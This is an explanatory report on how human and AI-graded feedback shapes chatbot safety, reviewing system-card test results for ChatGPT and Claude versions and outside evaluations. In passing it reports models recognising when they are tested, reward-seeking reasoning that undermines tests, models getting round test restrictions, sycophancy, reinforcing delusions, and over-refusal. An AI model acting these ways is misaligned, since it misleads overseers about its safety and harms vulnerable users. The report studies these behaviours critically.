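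Google is more explicit about using human preferences. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data as part of the post-training dataset, alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement-learning data. Google (2026) repeated the sentence in its EU training summary for Gemini, and the company used it again for Gemma 4, whose parameters anyone can download. The sentence doesn't give the proportions of each type of data, and it can't show what data went into Gemini 4.

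Even a full list of data sources would not show how many comparisons came from people and how many from AI. The questionnaire in the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that rates developers' openness, covers whether a company has people create or annotate data and whether it uses models to generate data. A developer would answer yes to both if its raters compared model-written answers, or if it used a thousand human comparisons and a billion AI ones. The number of labels would not measure their influence either, as the 1% of human safety comparisons in OpenAI's experiment showed.

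### Whether AI graders inherit human bias

AI graders have learned from human text and often from human ratings, so they may reproduce the biases that developers wanted to avoid. Mu's team acknowledges that moving feedback from people to language models could magnify the models' biases. OpenAI's use of earlier models to write training data for GPT-6 Astra could also carry those models' habits into the new one.

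Even a moderately biased grader can change an assistant's behaviour. For example, a grader might wrongly assign a probability of q that a plain answer to a harmless question about one religion is disallowed, and the remaining probability that it is ideal. Under the larger hand-set weights, the plain answer then earns 10(1 − q) − 10q, while a vague answer classed as acceptable but poor in style earns 3.3. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the vague answer earns more in total once q exceeds about one third. The assistant would then learn to be vague about that religion and direct about others.

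Average accuracy might not expose this. The largest grader in Mu's experiments correctly judged about 93.6% of the statements in the researchers' test set, while the smallest was right on 43.8%, worse than guessing. But the 93.6% figure doesn't show whether the errors are spread evenly across topics and groups of people. Human labelers and the automatic system also disagreed about which requests were harmless. Their labels matched on only 85% of the training prompts that the system had marked as safe to answer.

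The case for graders is that their mistakes are easier to find and correct. Mu's team could test each statement separately, see which ones the grader misjudged, and rewrite its instructions. The correction then applied to all the data at once, whereas with human raters it might mean discarding months of labels. For example, a rule could require a hotline that operates in the user's country, although the grader would still need to know where the user was.

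Human judgments also gave some support to the graders' ratings of GPT-5. The outside reviewers, who had not read OpenAI's policy, agreed with the graders that safe completions were at least as safe as refusals and more helpful. The main result is therefore unlikely to be only a quirk of the graders. This agreement is weaker evidence that the graders are unbiased, since people and graders may share the same biases.

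How well written rules work depends on what the grader has to judge. It can easily check whether an answer contains an apology, but has more difficulty telling whether the answer is supportive or respectful. Bhattacharjee's team found that criteria for such qualities can reward undeserved agreement. Mu and colleagues also expect their method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, and suggest combining it with human comparisons.

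The people making those comparisons read the answers, so they may also notice faults that a grader does not check for because nobody thought to include them in its rules. Bai and colleagues warned that with less need for human feedback, developers might release models that people had not thoroughly tested and observed.

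## ChatGPT and Claude, 2025 to 2026: published tests of successive versions

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, with a version meant to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 mental health experts contributed to the update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the new version gave 65 to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards.

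OpenAI and Anthropic publish test scores with most new versions, usually in a system card, a report on the version's training, tests and safeguards. The scores are good evidence of how a version did on its developer's tests, but much weaker evidence of why it did better or worse than the last one.

### What the clinicians did

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the experts wrote ideal answers to mental health prompts, analysed the models' answers, rated the safety of answers from different models, and advised on the general approach. Ideal answers can be used for supervised fine-tuning, and ratings of competing answers can be turned into preference pairs. OpenAI does not disclose how much of this material it used for training and how much it used only for testing.

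OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers on each topic. AI graders then scored the versions of 15 August and 3 October on difficult conversations:

| Topic | Acceptable answers, August version | Acceptable answers, October version | Estimated fall in inadequate answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% |
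| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% | 80% |

The "65 to 80%" comes from the last column. Its figures differ from the changes in test scores because the test conversations were unusually hard. On psychosis and mania, for example, the share of inadequate answers in the test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the estimated drop in real use was 65%.

Clinicians also rated more than 1,800 answers themselves and found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new version than from GPT-4o. Search Engine Journal attributes the 65 to 80% figure to OpenAI's internal evaluations and clinician review, but the clinicians' published comparison was with an older model, so it can't confirm the improvement since August. The clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors had, so even specialists don't provide a single standard for an AI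 grader to match on these questions.

With GPT-5.1, the next model in the series, OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance to the standard tests in its system cards. It had not tested for emotional reliance before releasing the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

### From GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol for subscribers and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna for everyone else. OpenAI's system card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), compares them with four earlier versions on the same tests. This is one of the longest published series of test results for a commercial assistant.

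Most of the tests use fixed conversations based on difficult examples from real use. The model writes the final answer, and an AI grader judges whether that answer breaks OpenAI's rules. In another set of tests, a simulated user talks to the model and reacts to what it writes, and the grader judges every message from the assistant. Each score is the share of answers or messages that did not break the rules:

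| Version | Self-harm, simulated user | Self-harm, fixed conversations | Gore | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.816 | 0.846 | 0.812 | 0.888 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.839 | 0.844 | 0.604 | 0.836 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.852 | 0.875 | 0.797 | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.967 | 0.937 | 0.827 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.765 | 0.914 |
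| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.911 | 0.932 | 0.865 | 0.974 |

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates are far higher than in ordinary use. It also ran the models without ChatGPT's filters, and it used their lowest reasoning setting because most people use that one.

In tests with a simulated user, the June update cut the share of messages that broke the self-harm rules from 14.8% to 3.3%. The share rose to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, still about half the rate of GPT-5.3 Instant. On fixed conversations about self-harm, Sol did as well as the June version. Sol's weakness therefore seems to lie in longer conversations that develop in response to the model's answers.

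These scores are per message, and a conversation contains many messages. If each conversation had ten assistant messages and violations occurred at random, 28% of conversations with the June version and 65% with Sol would contain at least one violation. Violations probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the real percentages lower.

The gore and sexual-content scores fell when GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3, recovered with the May update, and fell again with GPT-5.6 Sol. A new model may bring back faults that OpenAI had trained out of the old one. The test also favours a model that has already had updates, since OpenAI can find its failures and train on similar cases. But two model changes are too few to establish a pattern, and the self-harm scores did not fall with GPT-5.5.

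OpenAI reports that Sol's declines on gore and sexual content were statistically significant. The company relies on an additional filter to stop graphic erotic text from reaching users.

### How far the scores can be compared

Scores from different cards cannot be reliably compared. In its May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reported gore scores of 0.703 for that model and 0.867 for GPT-5.3 Instant. The August card lists 0.604 and 0.812 under the same names. Comparing GPT-5.3 Instant's score in the May card with Sol's 0.765 in the August card would show a drop of 0.102, while the drop within the August card is 0.047. OpenAI warns that its rules, graders and test conversations change, and that scores for an older model may come from a later version of it.

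Even within one card, some differences are meaningless because the tests are small. Sol's extremism score was 0.906, down from 0.943 for the June version. Every extremism score in the card matches a whole number of answers out of 53, so the drop may be only two answers. OpenAI does not count it as significant.

A grader can also penalise an answer that breaks no rule. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced one poor score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, though its policies permit such translations. It also ran a test closer to ordinary use. It took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. This test estimates how often problems would occur in practice, whereas the hard prompts show more clearly whether one version handles difficult cases better than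 another.

The August card also contains OpenAI's first separate tests for users under 18, with stricter rules:

| Test for users under 18 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
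| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |

OpenAI describes gains on age-restricted goods and sexual content but says it found no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions. That is hard to reconcile with the 17-point rise in the eating-disorder scores. Some of those scores are only 0.002 apart, which implies hundreds of graded answers, and if the answers were independent, a rise that large would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Perhaps many of the answers came from the same few prompts, or the statement about significance does not apply to every row.

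### A decline that appeared only in offline tests

OpenAI knew before release that Sol did worse than the June version in tests with simulated users who raised self-harm. It released Sol anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The company promised to keep monitoring Sol after launch and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

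Both results may be right, because the simulated users are adversarial and Sol may fail mainly with people who push the way they do. OpenAI may also have trained the June version on similar conversations, which would have given it an advantage on this test. Its score rose by more than 11 points in a single update, while its scores on most other tests changed much less.

The user trial may also have been too small to detect the problem. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, or 500 per million. If 1% of the answers to those messages were bad with the old version and 2% with the new one, a million messages to each version would produce about five bad answers from the old and ten from the new, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's trials may have been far larger, but the card doesn't give their size or the bad-answer rates.

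In April 2025, OpenAI had also released an update after good results with users, despite a warning from another kind of test. The evidence was better this time because the trial looked for undesirable answers instead of relying on how much users liked the answers. But users in a crisis are a tiny part of any trial, so a rise in undesirable answers to them may not show in the average.

### Answers that users had flagged as wrong

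OpenAI also uses user feedback to find factual errors. For one test in the August card, it took conversations that users of earlier models had reported as containing a mistake, removed identifying details, and had the new models answer the same prompts. An AI grader with web access then checked the claims in each answer.

The card has two other sets of prompts for the same purpose, one drawn from ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual errors by roughly 60% on all three sets compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. Luna reduced them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by roughly 30% on the other two sets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that the share of high-stakes answers with at least one error fell by 68% for Sol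 and 62% for Luna.

A test built from earlier models' mistakes can overstate a new model's improvement. If a model errs at random on one question in five, and a developer retests it on only the questions it got wrong, it will get four fifths of them right without having improved. OpenAI limits this problem by comparing the new models with fresh answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, not the original mistakes. Sol's gain was also about as large on the two sets that didn't depend on users' reports, so the choice of prompts probably explains little of it.

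The share of answers with at least one error also depends on length. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims contains an error 40% of the time, and one with eight claims 34%. Sol's answers were about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's on HealthBench, a test of health advice. In the example, that reduction would lower the share of answers with an error by about 16%, much less than the fall OpenAI found. OpenAI also had the grader count errors per claim, which removes most of the effect of length.

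For HealthBench itself, OpenAI corrects in the opposite direction, because longer answers have more chances to meet the grading criteria. The corrected score on its version for clinicians is

corrected score = raw score − 1.47 × (length − 2,000) / 500,

with length in characters. Sol's raw score of 56.6, with answers averaging 2,894 characters, becomes 54.0. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4 after the same correction, so the improvement does not come from longer answers.

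Using flagged answers as a test avoids one problem OpenAI had when it used thumbs ratings as a reward in 2025, because the model isn't rewarded for pleasing the user. But people can only flag the mistakes they notice, so the test will contain few of the persuasive errors that Wen's team found human judges approved.

### GPT-6

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, OpenAI reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations, and better on all six tests for users under 18. Astra also handled harmful requests more safely than the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer judgmental warnings, so its safety gains did not come simply from refusing more often.

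Another new test contains long conversations in which no single message reveals that a user intends self-harm or violence. Astra did considerably better than its predecessors at recognising the danger from the conversation as a whole.

On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores in the published card because it had run the tests with a wrong setting. OpenAI also tracks how often the model's written reasoning refers to how the model will be graded or monitored, and whether the model acts on this in ways that undermine the test. This behaviour corresponds in practice to the reward-seeking that Højmark's team measured in o3.

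ChatGPT moved to GPT-6 on 7 October, with GPT-6 Sol for paying users and GPT-6 Luna for everyone else. The release's card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), again reports tests with simulated users and with answers that users had flagged. It also covers MentalHealthBench, released two weeks earlier, which OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes as an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Earlier tests mostly dealt with emergencies, while this one includes everyday stress, difficult relationships and helping someone else, where an over-cautious answer can also be a failure.

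The Chinese journalist 鲍 reported in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* (2026) that OpenAI had updated the safety training data on cyberattacks, biological threats and violence. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.980 for safe answers to prompts about severe biological and chemical threats, up from 0.954 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of unsafe answers more than halved. It was also better at resisting persistent attempts to talk it out of its rules. In a test that restricted what the models could do, GPT-6 Luna got round the restrictions in 15.9% of cases, down from 27% for its predecessor, and GPT-6 Sol in 28%, down from 34%. OpenAI cautioned that the newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes these results harder to interpret.

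By 17 November OpenAI had published another card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists addenda for GPT-6.1 Terra and for an update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October. Outside testers therefore have only a few weeks to study a version before the next one replaces it.

### Successive versions of Claude

Reviewing OpenAI's July card, the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6* (2026), complained that it lacked much that Anthropic routinely includes. Anthropic has reported harmful compliance and false refusals side by side for longer than OpenAI. These figures come from its 2025 cards for Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each of which includes the model's predecessor:

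| Card | Model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 97.27% | 0.05% |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 0.08% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.22% | 0.15% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.29% | 0.02% |

Each update cut harmful compliance by more than half, and Sonnet 4.5 also refused fewer harmless requests. False refusals on these prompts were already so rare that the test could barely measure an improvement. As with Llama 2-Chat, a low false-refusal rate on easy questions is weak evidence about borderline ones.

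Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025) shows a larger gap between Claude Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5, on harder tests. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time and Opus 4.5 98.6%. In longer simulated conversations, the figures were 56% and 86%. The hardest test used real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. Anthropic had both models continue from a point where an older Claude model had already responded badly, and Opus 4.1 recovered in 36% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 70%.

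The results for sycophancy differed even more between tests. In simulated conversations judged by another model, the Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging users' delusions. But when the models had to continue real conversations in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the small model, Haiku 4.5, in 37%. Anthropic suggests a trade-off between warmth and resisting sycophancy. A model also tends to stay consistent with what it has apparently just written, as Meta found when its characters copied emojis from their own earlier replies.

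Anthropic has since released several generations of Claude, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. The 2025 figures illustrate how its tests work but should not be used to judge its current models.

### Tests by outsiders

In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research organisation, published a comparison of 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The team wrote profiles for 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and generated more than 50,000 conversations between them and the models. It used automated judges to check the conversations for 14 kinds of behaviour, which it had defined with over 30 clinical experts. Because every model was tested with the same simulated users, the results are easier to compare across versions and companies than those in the developers' own cards.

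Newer models did much better in obvious crises. They almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it, and they more often directed people to human support. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82% of the conversations, compared with roughly 2 to 36% for the newest models. This supports the general direction of OpenAI's and Anthropic's results, although the newest models still differ widely.

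OpenAI's much higher scores may be consistent with that range. Sol's score for mental health with a simulated user was 0.981 per message. Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, presumably half of them from the assistant. If each of those ten messages scored 0.981, about 17% of conversations would contain a violation. The two tests define bad answers differently, so the match shows only that a small error rate per message can become a large one per conversation.

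Transluce also found that recent models still helped when a request looked like an ordinary writing task, such as a story that seemed to be about the user's own suicide or a farewell note to relatives. This failure doesn't show up in the developers' headline scores. False refusals are also a real danger here, since many people write fiction about suicide without being at risk.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce privileged access, which let it test the consumer apps as well as the developer versions. The apps showed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer than the developer versions. Transluce could test only the developer versions of GPT-4o and other models that have left the apps, so the figures for those models may not match what consumers experienced. The study ends before the August update to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't show whether that update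 made the model worse in conversations about self-harm.

Common Sense Media reached a harsher verdict on OpenAI's product for teenagers. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the product failed in five key areas of the group's tests. The article appeared on 8 October, the day after ChatGPT moved to GPT-6, so the testing must have covered mostly earlier models. The results therefore do not rule out progress in GPT-6. The scores for users under 18 in the August card do not refute the criticism, because they measure whether the new models follow OpenAI's rules more often than the old ones. A reviewer may still consider the rules or the remaining failures unacceptable.

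### Public voting

Chatbot Arena, which the company LMArena now runs, provides another outside measure. Visitors vote between two models' answers without seeing the models' names, and the site turns the votes into Bradley-Terry ratings.

These ratings made the site influential and gave developers a reason to optimise for them. When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, an "experimental" version was in second place on the leaderboard. The downloadable version was a different model, and it ranked about 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised for human preferences. LMArena also changed its own policies.

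Later that month *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the site's rules favoured large companies. Companies could test several unreleased models privately and publish only the best result, and Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The site also shared data with companies very unequally. Singh's team estimated that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with openly available parameters together accounted for 29.7%.

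Testing many versions raises the best score even if all of them are equally good. Suppose each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of 27 such errors is on average about two standard deviations above zero, so the top-scoring version would appear about 10 points better than it is. On the Elo scale, a 10-point difference predicts a win rate of 51.4% instead of 50%. This advantage shrinks as more votes reduce the random error.

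LMArena replied that companies choose among versions that really differ, so picking the best one is not just luck. It compared the team's simulation to assuming that the best shooter in basketball is no better than the average player. It also pointed out that it publishes a rating only for the model a company releases and keeps collecting votes afterward. These are good answers to the claim that companies can publish a lucky score and keep it, but they don't address the concern about data, because a company that tries 27 versions learns far more about voters' tastes than one that tries a single version.

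To measure the effect of arena data, Singh's team fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did not improve its general knowledge. LMArena objected that the result does not show how many places a model would gain on the real leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses an AI grader and only 500 prompts. The two sides also disagreed about how well the site represented open models, partly because they defined "open" differently.

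LMArena said it would revise how it selects models for comparison. In 2025 it also made "style control" the default for its main ranking. This adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + β × (style of A − style of B)).

Style here means measurable features such as length, headings, bold text and lists, and β is how strongly voters respond to them. If two models are equally good but one wins 60% of votes because it writes longer answers, the ordinary formula rates it about 70 Elo points higher. The new term can remove that advantage, because each model's answers vary in length and the effect of length can be estimated from the votes. It can also lower a model's rating unfairly if the extra length contained something useful.

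No such correction exists for visitors' preference for answers that agree with them, which Bhattacharjee's team measured. Voters also seldom have time to check facts. A rise on the leaderboard is therefore reasonable evidence that people like a version's answers, but poor evidence that the version has become more accurate or safer.

### Why the cause of an improvement is usually unknown

These system cards compare finished products, so none of them isolates the effect of preference feedback. To isolate it, a developer would have to train two versions from the same base model, with the same data, rules and amount of training, and add the human comparisons to only one. OpenAI ran an experiment of this kind for its switch from refusals to safe completions.

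The October 2025 update comes closest, because GPT-5 Instant kept its name and only seven weeks separated the two versions. The clinicians' work probably mattered, since the largest improvements came on the topics they worked on. But they wrote example answers, rated other answers and helped with the standards for a good answer, so the higher scores could come from imitation, preference training, an AI grader applying clearer rules, or a combination. The new test also measures answers against those standards, so part of the gain may reflect rules that the August version never learned.

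GPT-5.5 Instant's rise from 0.852 to 0.967 with simulated users in June 2026 is similar. OpenAI released it as an update to an existing model, so a new base model is unlikely to explain the rise. New safety examples, new preference pairs or a changed reward could each explain it. Much more changed at once when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced it. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes the August version as optimised for everyday chats, and a separate version of Sol stayed in the company's coding and work products. Training for pleasant chats or the change of model may have worsened the model's behaviour with users at risk, and OpenAI has not published a test that separates the two.

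To make its models safer for teenagers, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on additional safety data, then built the under-18 rules into Astra's post-training from the start. It also switched on the protections for minors when it tested Astra on the prompts for teenagers. The improvement in Astra's scores for teenagers therefore reflects a new model, a new training method and any effect of those protections. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* states that the company trained the two smaller models with methods similar to Astra's, which makes it even harder to attribute their gains to any one change.

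Filters make the product harder to judge from outside, because users see the model and the filters together. OpenAI runs most of its model tests without filters, so a better filter can't raise those scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards that were adapted to each model in the family and changed at the same time as the models. If fewer people receive a dangerous answer after such a release, the model may have learned to write fewer of them, or a filter may have stopped more.
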